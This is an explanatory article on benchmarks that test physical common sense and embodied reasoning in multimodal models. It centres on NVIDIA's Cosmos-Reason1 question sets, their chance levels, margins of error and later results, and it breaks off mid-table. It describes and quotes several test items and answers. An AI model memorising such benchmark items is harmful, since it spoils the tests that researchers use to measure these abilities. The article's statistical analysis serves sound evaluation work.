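# Benchmarks for physical common sense and embodied reasoning in multimodal language models

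## What these tests ask and the terms needed to read them

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images or video as well as text, and answers in text. Companies and universities have built a growing number of tests of how well such models understand the physical world: where things are, in what order events happened, what objects can and cannot do, and what a person, robot or vehicle should do next. In most of these tests, the model gets a short video, a question about it and a few options to choose from. Developers hope to use such models to plan the actions of robots and cars, but a good result on a general-knowledge exam is weak evidence that a model can follow what happens in front of a camera.

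*Cosmos-Reason1* (2025), a paper by the chipmaker NVIDIA, introduced a family of models and several sets of test questions. Four questions from the paper give an idea of the range.

For the question about space, NVIDIA's researchers cut eight pictures into quarters, shuffled the 32 pieces and showed them to the model as frames of a video. The first piece showed a shirtless man exercising, and the model had to pick the piece that belonged to its right. That requires finding the other pieces of the same picture and working out how they fit together. An early version of NVIDIA's own model chose the piece that came next in the video, confusing "to the right of" with "after".

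In the time example, the model is given a clip of a hand, a container of pink powder and a green bowl, and has to determine whether it is playing forward or backward. It has to detect that the powder is rising and use the fact that poured powder falls. The early version identified the scene as pouring, reasoned that pouring is normal, and wrongly answered "forward".

In the physics question, a simulated robot arm moves dishes on a table while the camera circles the scene and returns. The question is whether any object went out of sight and did not come back. Answering correctly requires tracking every dish while something blocks the view, and distinguishing a dish that has vanished from one the arm has carried elsewhere.

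The next-action question shows the view from a car on a residential street with parked cars and oncoming traffic. The options are to turn right, turn left, change to the right lane or change to the left lane. The model must interpret the road and its rules and judge where the driver is heading. None of the options fits well, and NVIDIA's researchers call the question ambiguous. After further training, their model rejected all four answers, a sensible reply that a multiple-choice answer key doesn't include.

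### Physical common sense, embodied reasoning and embodiment

The questions about the puzzle, the powder and the dishes test physical common sense, which is general knowledge of what is possible, impossible or likely in the physical world, regardless of one's body. NVIDIA divides it into space, time and fundamental physics, with 16 subcategories. The driving question tests embodied reasoning, which is reasoning about what an agent with a particular body can do, has done or should do next. The agent's kind of body, called its embodiment, matters because different bodies can do different things in the same scene. For example, a person can step over a kerb that would stop a small wheeled robot.

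*Cosmos-Reason1* lists four abilities that embodied reasoning requires: making sense of messy sensory input, predicting the effects of actions, respecting physical limits and learning from interaction. Its tests leave out learning from interaction and use three types of question that recur across the field. In task-completion verification, the model judges whether a clip shows a task, or part of one, done successfully. In affordance questions, it judges whether an object or scene makes an action possible for a given agent. In next-action prediction, it predicts the most plausible next step towards a stated goal.

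In *A Little Less Conversation, A Little More Action, Please*, the cognitive scientists Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024) define physical common-sense reasoning as the capacity to perceive, understand and predict the behaviour of objects. They argue that question sets don't test whether a model can use that knowledge to act, and that real scenes don't come with a clear question and a single right answer. Fixed questions can also leak into the training data of later models, and few of these sets have independent evidence, from people or animals, that they measure what their makers intend. This last criticism applies less to tests that grew out of research on infants. To address these problems, Mecattaf and colleagues had models steer an agent around a simulated arena.

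### How a model receives a video

Software picks still frames from a video, so the model receives no continuous motion. A component called a vision encoder then turns each frame into tokens, the units in which a language model also handles text. The larger model in *Cosmos-Reason1*, called 56B for its 56 billion parameters, takes at most 32 evenly spaced frames from a clip and no more than 2 per second. The software resizes each frame to 448 by 448 pixels. The encoder divides the frame into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 tokens. A further step merges each two-by-two block of tokens into one, leaving 256 tokens per frame, each covering 28 by 28 pixels.

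Up to a length of 16 seconds, a clip gets its full 2 frames per second. After that the cap of 32 frames takes over and the gaps widen. For a 60-second clip:

- 60 seconds ÷ 32 frames = one frame about every 1.9 seconds
- 32 frames × 256 tokens = 8,192 tokens

A ten-minute clip would also become 8,192 tokens, with almost 19 seconds between frames.

A cup that slides off a table 75 centimetres high reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds. In a one-minute clip, where frames are 1.9 seconds apart, the chance that any frame catches the cup in the air is roughly one in five. More often the model gets one frame with the cup on the table and another with it on the floor, and has to infer the fall. The frames can also miss a bounce, a brief slip in a robot's grip or a single flash of an indicator light, and when two short events happen in the same gap, the frames don't show which came first. Shorter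 clips reduce the problem but don't remove it. Even at 2 frames per second, the falling cup appears in one frame at most, so the frames don't show its speed. In a 20-second driving clip, a car at 25 miles an hour covers about seven metres between one frame and the next.

Some wrong answers therefore occur because the sampled frames did not include the decisive moment. Sampling rules also differ between models, so two models' scores on the same clips partly reflect the input each model received. NVIDIA's smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, for example, keeps the video processing of Qwen2.5-VL, the model NVIDIA built it from.

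### Reading a score

Multiple choice is popular because a program can mark it by comparing the model's chosen option with the answer key. The score is the percentage of matches. NVIDIA's researchers mark only the final answer, so a correct letter reached through bad reasoning gets full credit. A mathematics test has problems with a definite solution and is marked on the final answer or the proof. A coding test requires a working program and is marked by running that program on prepared cases.

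The chance level is the score that random guessing would get: 50% on yes/no questions and 25% on questions with four options. A score means little without it. A score of 55% is a tenth of the way from chance to perfect on yes/no questions, but four tenths of the way on four-option questions.

Luck also enters through the small number of questions. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

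√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

and the usual 95% range extends about two standard errors either way. Take a model that gets 50% on 100 questions. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, so the score is uncertain by about 10 points in each direction. With four options per question, this model is clearly doing better than guessing. With yes/no questions its result is just what guessing would produce, though a model with a true ability of 58% could easily get it too. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many questions.

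The gap between two models' scores is even less certain. If each model scores near 50% on a separate set of 100 questions, the difference between them is uncertain by about 14 points. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows that range if the analysis compares their answers question by question. Asking several questions about one video increases the uncertainty, because a model that misreads the clip may miss all of them. The simple formula ignores this, so it makes the score look more precise than it is. Miller (2024) argues in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for using this kind of statistics in language model evaluations generally. These methods cannot correct for a badly written question, or for one that the model answers without using the image or video.

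The blind test checks for that last possibility by giving the model the question without the image or video. *SAW-Bench* (2026), a test of awareness of one's surroundings, runs a language-only model this way to estimate how well a model can do from wording and general knowledge alone. A shortcut is a regularity that lets a model answer correctly without the ability being tested.

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) ran a blind test, giving OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 522 visual tasks with the pictures and videos removed and three attempts at each. The model passed 4 tasks on all three attempts and 67 at least once. Some passes were luck. One task asked whether a seated musician could reach out and touch the conductor, and the model said the conductor was too far away, which happened to be right. Another asked what had created the muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing. That wording already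 suggested a flood or mudslide, and the model also described uprooted trees and torn-away banks it had never seen. More attempts are enough to expose the guess about the musician, but the channel question needs rewriting.

Blind scores can be much higher. Without seeing the images, GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a widely used set of college-level questions with images. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), the New York University paper that reports this figure, argues that blind tests are still too lenient. They measure what a model can already answer without looking, but not what it could learn from patterns in the test itself, such as a type of question whose answer is usually "left". The paper proposes training a small text-only model on part of a test's questions and options, then trying it on the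 rest. On MMMU the small model learned little, so GPT-4o's blind success came from knowledge it already had. A low blind score shows only that the text is not enough, not that the model makes good use of the video.

### Where the tests came from

Many of the physics questions come from experiments on babies. Psychologists use the term intuitive physics for the expectations about objects that people hold from infancy, such as that a hidden object still exists. Jean Piaget thought this expectation began at about nine months, when infants start to search for hidden things. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) suspected that younger infants had the same expectation but could not yet coordinate a search, so they devised a test that required only looking.

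The 21 infants in the study, about five months old, watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box behind it. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, it swung through the full 180 degrees, as though the box were gone, then swung back to reveal the box still there. The infants had already seen the full swing, so novelty alone should have made them look longer at the shorter one. Instead, they looked longer at the impossible event. A control experiment, with the box beside the screen and out of its path, supported the conclusion that they looked longer because of the hidden box.

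Researchers still disagree about how much can be inferred when infants look longer at an event. *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour* (Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues, 2024) pooled 76 studies of physical and psychological expectations, with 1,899 infants. On average, the infants looked about 2.1 seconds longer at unexpected events, a modest effect (0.29 standard deviations) about as large as the effect of visual novelty. The two effects varied with different factors, which counts against the view that infants merely react to visual change. Evidence that weak results had gone unpublished was mixed. *No clear evidence for a domain-general violation of expectation effect* (Michel, Langeloh and colleagues, 2025) found no sign of surprise in the pupils of 9- to 10-month-olds, although only 21 of the 65 infants tested gave enough usable data. The infant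 evidence consists of average differences across groups and does not show whether an individual infant passes or fails, so a claim that a model understands physics as well as a five-month-old has no exact meaning.

Riochet, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2018) applied the method to machines in the first IntPhys test, described in *IntPhys 2019* (the title dates from a revision). They used a game engine to make short films about whether objects persist, keep their shape and move along continuous paths. The films come in matched sets of four. One or two objects stand in view, a screen rises and falls, and one or two objects remain. The film is possible if the number of objects stays the same and impossible if it changes. The possible and impossible films in a set contain exactly the same frames in different combinations, so the answer can't be determined from any single frame. Later tests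 apply the same idea using minimal pairs, which are two nearly identical items that have different correct answers and are scored together.

A system taking the test scores each film for plausibility, and makes an error on a set when it scores the impossible films higher than the possible ones. On the persistence films, the better of the two baseline networks made errors on 7% of sets when the change happened in plain view and on 52%, no better than chance, when it happened behind the screen. Volunteers rating the films made errors on 18% of the visible persistence cases and 30% of the hidden ones, and on 47% of the hidden breaks in an object's path. According to the test's successor, *IntPhys 2* (2025), video-prediction models such as V-JEPA now do very well on the original. Riochet and colleagues also noted that a system could have excellent physical expectations and still fail to connect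 them with words, a limit that bears directly on language models.

Text-only tests developed alongside those with pictures. In *PIQA* (Bisk, Zellers and colleagues, 2019), each item states a goal and two solutions that often differ by only a word or two. For making an outdoor pillow, the choice is between blowing into a trash bag and tying it with a rubber band, or blowing into a tin can. The items were meant to be difficult because they rely on facts people rarely write down, such as that a toothpick is a poor tool for applying eyeshadow. People scored 95% and the best model of the time 77%, with chance at 50%. Even then, Bisk and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect that models trained on enough web text would overtake people. Such a result would show knowledge about objects, but a test without pictures cannot measure whether a model recognises what is happening to the objects in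 front of it.

*CLEVRER* (Yi, Gan and colleagues, 2019) pairs 20,000 simulated five-second videos of cubes, spheres and cylinders colliding on a tabletop with more than 300,000 generated questions. The questions ask what is in the clip, what caused an event, what will happen next, and what would have happened without one of the objects. The simulation ran for two seconds beyond the end of each clip, which supplied the answers about what happens next. The chance level depends heavily on the marking. On the questions about causes, random guessing got half of the individual options right but only 8% of whole questions, because a question counted as correct only if every option was right. A model that had learned from the wording alone got 60% of the options right, so the questions contained some shortcuts despite careful balancing.

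The strongest general-purpose system in that study correctly answered 86% of the descriptive questions and 25% of those about what would have happened under different conditions, where guessing would get 10%. It had trained on thousands of CLEVRER clips, all showing the same few shapes on the same kind of tabletop. NVIDIA's researchers based their physical common sense questions on internet videos instead.

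## NVIDIA's 604 video questions on space, time and physics

The physical common sense test in *Cosmos-Reason1* (March 2025) has 604 questions about 426 video clips. The clips come from the internet, so no simulator can supply the answers. People had to watch the clips and write both the questions and the answer key.

### The 16 subcategories

NVIDIA's researchers based the questions on what they call an ontology, an organised list of what a model should understand. The example questions in this table illustrate the ontology's 16 subcategories and are not items from the test.

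| Category | Subcategory | Example question | What the answer mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Relationship | Is the mug on the cook's left or right? | Positions and points of view |
| Space | Plausibility | Could the sofa fit through that doorway? | Size and shape |
| Space | Affordance | Can the toddler reach the door handle? | How an object relates to a body |
| Space | Environment | Does the clip show a workshop or a kitchen? | Recognising a scene |
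| Time | Actions | What does the woman do with the spanner? | Recognising an activity |
| Time | Order | Did the man put on gloves before he opened the oven? | Remembering a sequence |
| Time | Causality | What made the bicycle fall over? | Physics, or knowledge of people and rules |
| Time | Camera | Does the camera circle the statue, or does the statue turn? | Separating camera movement from object movement |
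| Time | Planning | The cook has chopped the onions and heated the pan. What should come next? | Knowing how tasks usually go |
| Physics | Attributes | Is the ball rubber or steel? | Recognising materials, sometimes from how they move |
| Physics | States | Has the butter melted by the end? | Noticing a visible change |
| Physics | Object permanence | How many coins are still under the cup? | Keeping track of hidden objects |
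| Physics | Mechanics | Which way will the stack of boxes topple? | Forces, balance and motion |
| Physics | Electromagnetism | Is the second dog real or a reflection? | How light behaves |
| Physics | Thermodynamics | Why has the kitchen window steamed up? | Heat and changes of temperature |
| Physics | Anti-physics | Does anything in the clip break the laws of physics? | Expectations about ordinary events |

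Only mechanics, electromagnetism and thermodynamics share their names with branches of physics, and even these questions don't always require a model to infer much physics from the video. Language models' training text includes many explanations of why windows steam up, so to answer the example in the table, a model only has to recognise the wet window and perhaps a boiling pan. The question about toppling boxes is a better test, because the answer depends on how that particular stack leans.

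Anti-physics is NVIDIA's term for events that defy physical laws, such as a broken glass that reassembles itself. To spot one, a model needs expectations about how things normally behave, so this subcategory and object permanence are the closest to the infant experiments. But because a camera can't film an impossible event, someone must have reversed, edited, animated or computer-generated the clip. A model may detect a clumsy cut or an artificial texture without having any expectation about gravity. IntPhys avoided this problem by using the same frames in its possible and impossible films. Found footage allows this only when clips are reversed, as they were in NVIDIA's separate forward-or-backward test.

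The time category is the furthest from physics. Telling a moving camera from a moving object matters to a robot, whose camera moves whenever it does, but this takes perception and geometry. In planning questions, a model can get much of the answer from knowledge of recipes and repair manuals. Causality can be physical, as when a ball knocks over a lamp, or a matter of rules, as when a driver stops at a red light.

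Affordance fits poorly in this list because it depends on one's body, and physical common sense isn't supposed to. For example, whether someone can reach a door handle depends on their height. Affordances also appear in the paper's embodied questions, so the boundary between the two tests is less clear than the definitions suggest.

NVIDIA's blog post *How Do You Teach an AI Model to Reason?* gives three examples of common sense: birds can't fly backwards, mirrors are reflective and ice melts into water. The first has an exception, because hummingbirds can fly backwards. Much of what people call common sense is rules of thumb with exceptions, and a model that knows an exception can be marked wrong on a yes/no question.

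Other benchmarks, including PIQA and IntPhys, define physical common sense more narrowly. *Generative Physical AI in Vision* (2025), a survey of the field, names such inconsistent definitions as one of the main obstacles to comparing models. NVIDIA's definition is broad, which is useful because a robot in a kitchen needs nearly everything in the table. But two models can get the same total score with quite different strengths, and one of them may be poor at physics.

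### From 5,737 questions to 604

Annotators wrote 5,737 questions (2,828 yes/no and 2,909 multiple-choice) about more than 1,000 clips. Reviewers then selected about one in ten by hand, keeping 336 yes/no and 268 multiple-choice questions. This kind of selection can remove badly worded questions, but it also gives the reviewers a lot of influence over how hard the test is and what it mostly measures.

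The final set has 80 questions about space, 298 about time and 226 about physics. Time makes up nearly half of the test and physics 37%. The physics share includes questions about attributes and states, which a model can often answer by recognising what is in the picture.

Each subcategory has even fewer questions. If the physics questions were divided evenly among the seven subcategories, each would have about 32, and a score near 60% would be uncertain by 17 points either way. With 20 questions in each space subcategory, the uncertainty would be 21 points. The test is too small to show that a model is good at mechanics but bad at thermodynamics, for example, unless the difference is very large.

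The chance level depends on how many options the multiple-choice questions have. *physical ai bench understanding*, a public file of questions for a later test that includes these 604, has four answer slots per question, and yes/no questions fill two of them. Random guessing would then get

(336 × ½ + 268 × ¼) / 604 = 235 / 604 = 38.9%

The paper on the later test reports exactly this figure for random guessing. By category, it gives 41.5% for space, 38.8% for time and 38.3% for physics. Space is a little higher because about two thirds of its questions are yes/no, compared with just over half in the other categories.

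### The 2025 scores and their margins of error

In NVIDIA's results, published with the test, GPT-4o scored 55.6%, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 59.9% and NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1-56B scored 60.2%. Each figure is the unweighted average of a model's scores in the three categories, and random guessing would average 39.5%. The best model was about a third of the way from chance to a perfect score.

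In this average, the 80 space questions count as much as the 298 time questions. One more correct answer about space raises the average by 0.42 points (1/80, divided by three), and one more about time raises it by 0.11. Cosmos-Reason1-56B led o1 by 0.3 points, so one more correct answer about space would have put o1 ahead.

The usual formula gives the margin of error. For a model that answers about 60% of questions correctly, the standard errors and 95% ranges are:

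| Category | Questions | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 80 | 5.5 points | about 11 points either way |
| Time | 298 | 2.8 points | about 5.6 points either way |
| Physics | 226 | 3.3 points | about 6.4 points either way |

The standard error of the average combines all three:

⅓ × √(5.5² + 2.8² + 3.3²) ≈ 2.3 points

The published average, which weights the three categories equally, is therefore uncertain by about 4.5 points either way. If every question counted equally, the uncertainty would be 3.9 points. The space questions make up 13% of the test but produce about 60% of the uncertainty in the published average. Weighting the categories equally is defensible, because otherwise the annotators' preference for questions about time determines the result. But with so few space questions, equal weighting reduces precision about as much as discarding a quarter of the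 test would.

The difference between two models is uncertain by about 6.5 points if their errors are unrelated, so GPT-4o's 4.6-point deficit to Cosmos-Reason1-56B is within that margin. Comparing the models question by question would probably narrow the margin somewhat, but not nearly enough to make a 0.3-point lead meaningful. All three models clearly beat guessing, by 16 to 21 points.

These margins are slightly too narrow, because some clips have more than one question. In the extreme case, the test would contain only 426 independent results, which would widen the margins by about a fifth if the questions were spread fairly evenly over the clips.

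### Later results on the same questions

*PAI-Bench* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) includes the test in a larger collection that also covers video generation. This version of the test has the same number of questions, clips and items per category as NVIDIA's. The researchers work at Georgia Tech and Carnegie Mellon University and thank NVIDIA's Cosmos team for supporting the project, so their run of the test is separate from NVIDIA's but not fully independent.

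Zhou and colleagues gave most models 16 frames per clip and asked them to write out their reasoning before answering. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning effort. A small language model then extracted the chosen option from each response. Their main average counts every question equally. The average in the last column of this table instead weights categories equally, as NVIDIA does, so that the scores can be compared with those from March 2025. The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba.

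| | Space | Time | Physics | Average, questions weighted equally | Average, categories weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 41.5 | 38.8 | 38.3 | 38.9 | 39.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55.0 | 46.6 | 46.9 | 47.8 | 49.5 |
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 57.0 | 59.7 | 58.6 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 65.0 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| GPT-5 | 63.8 | 65.8 | 61.5 | 63.9 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 56.2 | 69.5 | 61.9 | 64.9 | 62.5 |
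| People | 92.1 | 94.3 | 95.0 | 93.6 | 93.8 |

Whether GPT-5 or Qwen3-VL-235B scores higher depends on the weighting. If every question counts equally, Qwen3-VL-235B leads by a point, with 392 of the 604 common sense questions correct against GPT-5's 386. With NVIDIA's weighting, GPT-5 leads by about a point, because it did better on the few space questions. Zhou and colleagues call it surprising that Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, did better on their test as a whole, which also includes the embodied questions. But if exactly one of the two models was right on 30% of the 604 questions, or about 180, luck alone could easily give one of them a lead of 20, so a lead of six doesn't show which model is better.

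The gains from older to newer models came mostly from the time questions. GPT-5 answered 26 more of these correctly than GPT-4o, but only four more about physics and two more about space. Qwen3-VL-235B answered 35 more time questions and ten more physics questions correctly than Qwen2.5-VL-72B, but seven fewer about space. Both newer models seem better at following a sequence of events. It is hard to tell whether they also improved at physics, because with 226 physics questions, a real gain of several percentage points could go unnoticed.

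More reasoning made a larger difference for GPT-5. At medium effort, its score rose from 63.9% to 71.4%, a gain of 45 correct answers, which is too many to attribute to luck. The higher score is just over half of the way from random guessing to a perfect score. Four Qwen3-VL models have thinking versions, which reason longer before they answer. Some of these scored higher than the regular versions and some lower, but none by more than 15 questions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Qwen models reason only in text, so they can't recover a detail they missed in the frames, whereas GPT-5 also reasons with images. This is plausible, but GPT-5 differs from the Qwen models in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that this difference is the cause.

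People's scores suggest that most of the questions have a clear answer. The reported human average is 93.6%, although the table's columns would give 94.3%. On either figure, people disagreed with the answer key on only about 6% of questions, so faulty questions can't explain most of the 29% that GPT-5 got wrong at medium effort. The people came from a team of annotators, who may find such questions easier than the general public would.

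#### Blind tests and the number of frames

Zhou and colleagues also varied the number of frames shown to GPT-5 and three Qwen3-VL models, using all their video questions, including the embodied ones. Without any frames, the models scored at about chance, so the test, unlike MMMU, gave them little opportunity to answer from wording and general knowledge. They also did clearly worse with one frame than with 32, so many of the questions depend on seeing more than one moment.

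However, the scores stopped rising beyond eight frames. Zhou and colleagues suggest that eight frames may already contain what the models need, and that the models' reasoning is the limit. They also suggest that closely spaced frames look so alike that models mistake slow movement for a still scene. It may also be that few of the questions depend on brief events. In that case, the test mostly measures whether a model understands what changed between a few still pictures, and is a weaker measure of whether it can judge speed or follow a collision.

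#### How much the set-up matters

GPT-4o scored 55.6% in NVIDIA's table and 59.3% in Zhou and colleagues' results with the same questions and weighting. The 3.7-point difference must come from something else, such as the frames, the prompt, the version of GPT-4o or variation between runs. It is more than ten times NVIDIA's lead over o1.

Scores for a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, also differ between sources. NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason2*, a model description with scores from April 2026, gives it 58.4%, while Zhou and colleagues gave it 55.0%. The NVIDIA score comes from a row named "CR Common", which almost certainly refers to this test, since all six scores in the row correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 604. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the two sources are only half a point apart. Comparisons within one table are therefore safer than comparisons between tables, where a difference of three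 or four points may have nothing to do with the models.

Cosmos-Reason2 is NVIDIA's further-trained version of Qwen3-VL, and the table compares each size with the model that it started from:

| Size | Qwen3-VL | Cosmos-Reason2 | Additional correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 49.7 | 54.3 | 28 |
| 8B | 58.4 | 64.2 | 35 |
| 32B | 63.4 | 65.9 | 15 |

All three model sizes improved, but the largest improved the least, by 2.5 points. That gain is too small to distinguish from chance without the model's answers to individual questions.

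GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, still has the highest score in these results, at 71.4%. The tables don't include GPT-6 Astra or other recent models, so they don't show how close the best systems of late 2026 come to human performance. NVIDIA reports that its 2026 model Cosmos 3 leads on PAI-Bench, but that collection also scores video generation, so the claim alone doesn't show how well Cosmos 3 answers these questions.

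#### Training on similar questions

NVIDIA's gains are also hard to interpret because its models trained on very similar material. The reinforcement learning stage of *Cosmos-Reason1*, which rewards a model for choosing the correct option, used 5,133 annotated questions about physical common sense. That is exactly 5,737 minus the 604 in the test, so these were probably the questions that the reviewers had not selected.

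If so, the training questions came from the same annotators and pool of clips. Training on them could teach a model more about space, time and physics, but it could also teach the annotators' habits, such as which answer is usually correct when a question asks whether something is possible. In Zhou and colleagues' results, Cosmos-Reason1-7B got 53.1%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it started from, got 45.7%. That is a gain of 45 questions, the same as GPT-5 gained from more reasoning without any new training.

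Cosmos-Reason2 has a similar advantage: according to NVIDIA, its training data include everything used for Cosmos-Reason1-7B, along with IntPhys and CLEVRER.

A blind test before and after training could help separate the two explanations. If the trained model also improved without the video, it would have learned something about the questions themselves. Zhou and colleagues' blind runs don't settle this because they included no Cosmos model. The 5,133 remaining questions would also suit the stricter check proposed in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, which would involve training a small text-only model on them and measuring how far above 38.9% it scores on the 604.

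## NVIDIA's 610 questions on the actions of people, robots and vehicles

The embodied reasoning test in *Cosmos-Reason1* has 610 questions. Unlike the 604 common sense questions, most of them come from research datasets of people or robots carrying out tasks, and many of the answers come from the notes that accompany the recordings.

### Four abilities and five kinds of agent

NVIDIA's ontology for embodied reasoning is a grid that crosses four abilities with five kinds of agent: humans, animals, robot arms, humanoid robots and autonomous vehicles. The examples in this table are illustrative and don't come from the paper.

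| Ability | Person | Robot arm or humanoid | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making sense of messy sensory input | Finding the right screw in a full drawer | Telling whether the gripper really holds the cup | Noticing a cyclist behind a parked van |
| Predicting the effects of actions | Knowing that a full pan will spill if it tilts | Knowing that a push will topple the stack | Knowing that braking takes longer on a wet road |
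| Respecting physical limits | Not trying to lift an engine alone | Not reaching for a shelf beyond the arm's range | Not attempting a turn that is too tight |
| Learning from interaction | Pressing harder after a lid fails to open | Gripping harder after a bottle slips | Braking earlier after a first skid |

The grid implies that very different bodies share the same abilities. To test this, NVIDIA would have to report a score for each cell and check whether a model that can predict the effects of a hand's movements can also predict the effects of a car's. It reports scores by dataset instead, and none of the datasets is about animals.

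NVIDIA's researchers left the last row, learning from interaction, for future work. More questions of the same kind wouldn't test this skill, because an agent has to act, see the result and then act differently, and a recorded clip stays the same whatever the model answers.

### Three types of question

In task-completion verification, the model must compare the state of the scene with the goal. In one clip, a robot making coffee has to pick up the cup from the coffee machine but ends up holding a different cup. A model that only checks whether the robot is holding a cup will wrongly call the step a success.

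The answer to an affordance question can change from one moment to the next. A one-armed robot with a plate in its gripper can't open a cupboard until it puts the plate down, though a person holding a plate could use their other hand.

Next-action prediction takes up the largest part of the test. It combines knowledge of the task with a judgement about how far the agent has got. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Brain-0.7*, a paper from the company ACE Robotics and two universities, give a precise version of this. They describe a task as a set of steps, some of which must come before others. At any moment, a step is a correct next step if

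- the agent has not finished it, and
- the agent has finished every step that must come before it.

Several steps can meet both conditions unless the order of the steps is completely fixed. For example, someone making tea can put the bag in the cup before or after filling the kettle, so if the recording stops before either step, the question has two right answers.

### The six sources

| Source | Who acts | Questions | What most questions ask |
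|---|---|---|---|
| HoloAssist | People, seen through a head-worn camera | 100 | Next action |
| BridgeData V2 | A robot arm | 100 | Next action |
| AgiBot | A humanoid robot | 100 | Next action |
| RoboVQA | Robots, people, and people using grasping tools | 110 | Success, affordance and planning |
| RoboFail | A robot arm | 100 | Success, and whether the next step is possible |
| Private driving clips | Cars | 100 | What the car can do or will do next |

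With HoloAssist, BridgeData V2 and AgiBot, the test can include much the same question about three different embodiments. RoboVQA adds variety within a single dataset, because it has both robots and people carrying out similar instructions.

RoboFail differs from the other datasets. NVIDIA's researchers wrote its questions by hand and meant them to be hard, and its clips last three to five minutes, while most of the others last one to ten seconds. A model that takes 32 frames from a RoboFail clip gets one frame every six to nine seconds, so a robot could easily drop something and carry on between frames.

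NVIDIA owns the driving clips. Its *Benchmark Example*, a guide to running the test, lists them among the downloads, but a 2025 version of the public release, NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Reason1-Benchmark*, has folders for only the other five sources. Both outside studies discussed below use the 510 questions from those five, so NVIDIA is the only source for the driving scores.

### Making a question from a recording

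To turn a recording into a next-action question, NVIDIA's researchers cut out a short segment, usually one step of a longer task. They state the overall goal, use the step that came next as the right answer and draw the wrong options from other steps of the same task. People then refine the questions.

*How Good are Foundation Models in Step-by-Step Embodied Reasoning?* (Dissanayake, Heakl et al., 2025) reproduces a question of this kind. The goal is to pick up produce in a supermarket, and the agent is holding a purple onion. The model has to choose between retrieving an onion from the shelf and placing the held onion into a plastic bag in the shopping cart. Both steps belong to the task, so the model must see that the agent has already done the first one.

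Options from unrelated tasks would be much easier to rule out. If the alternative to bagging the onion were "start the lawnmower", a model could answer without the video. But a weakness of the method is that a task may not have enough wrong options. The onion task had only one, and the remaining two slots contain the word "None", so a guess has a 50% chance of being right.

Other weaknesses are harder to spot. While building their own training questions from recordings, Wang and colleagues found that the correct option was sometimes systematically the longest. They also made 114 pairs of stricter questions from recordings of people in kitchens. Both questions in a pair have the same wording and options, but the video stops at a different moment, so the right answer changes. Qwen3.5-9B, a general model from Alibaba, correctly answered 47% of the questions about one moment and 42% about the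 other, but got both right in only 16% of the pairs. After training on questions about task recordings, it got both right in 54%. NVIDIA's questions aren't paired, so a model can answer one correctly without showing that it would change its answer if the video stopped at a different moment.

### Why "water the plant" has several next steps

*Cosmos-Reason1* uses the task "water the plant" to illustrate another difficulty. Suppose that a clip ends just as a robot's hand closes around a watering can. Each of these describes what should happen next:

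- raise the hand by ten centimetres
- lift the can off the table
- carry the can to the plant
- pour water into the pot

The first is a movement, the second and third are parts of the task, and the fourth is close to the goal. None of them contradicts the others. If two of them appear as options, the answer key will mark one right and the other wrong, depending on how finely the dataset's annotators happened to divide the task.

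Datasets divide activities into steps at different levels of detail. One may record "make coffee" as three steps and another as twelve, so a model that has learned one dataset's conventions has an advantage on questions from that dataset. To address this, NVIDIA specifies the level of detail in the wording of its questions. The supermarket question states that the agent is performing one subtask out of many and asks for the "most plausible next immediate subtask". Every option is at that level, which rules out answers such as "raise the hand by ten centimetres".

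This helps with the watering can but not with the tea, where two steps at the same level are both reasonable. The recording shows only what one person or robot did, so on such questions the model has to predict that agent's habits. An answer marked wrong may still be a good plan.

### The 2025 scores

NVIDIA reports these scores on its project page. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. The last average is the mean of the six scores above it.

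| Source | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o | o1 | Cosmos-Reason1-56B | Cosmos-Reason1-7B | Cosmos-Reason1-7B after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeData V2 | 25.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 65.0 | 58.8 | 73.5 |
| RoboVQA | 78.2 | 71.8 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 86.8 |
| AgiBot | 29.0 | 32.0 | 44.0 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 54.2 |
| HoloAssist | 44.0 | 65.0 | 63.0 | 57.8 | 63.0 | 60.0 |
| Driving | 37.0 | 46.0 | 37.0 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 67.0 |
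| RoboFail | 67.0 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 66.2 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Average | 46.7 | 53.3 | 54.5 | 63.7 | 61.8 | 67.3 |

The rows have different chance levels because RoboVQA and RoboFail consist largely of yes/no questions, while the questions from BridgeData V2, AgiBot and HoloAssist mostly have four options. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did no better than guessing on BridgeData V2. On RoboVQA, o1's 80% is three fifths of the way from chance to a perfect score, and its 44% on AgiBot is a quarter of the way. The general models' scores of 61% to 67% on RoboFail are weaker than they look, at only a fifth to a third of the way.

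With 100 questions, a score near 60% has a margin of error of almost 10 points either way, so most differences within a row could be due to chance. The margin for the averages is about 4 points. NVIDIA's models clearly beat the others on average, which raises the question of what they learned.

### Where the 10-point gain came from

NVIDIA reports that the first stage of training improved the 7B model by 11.1 points and the 56B model by 10.2, each compared with the model it started from. This table breaks down the gains by source.

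| Source | 7B, first stage | 7B, reinforcement learning | 56B, first stage |
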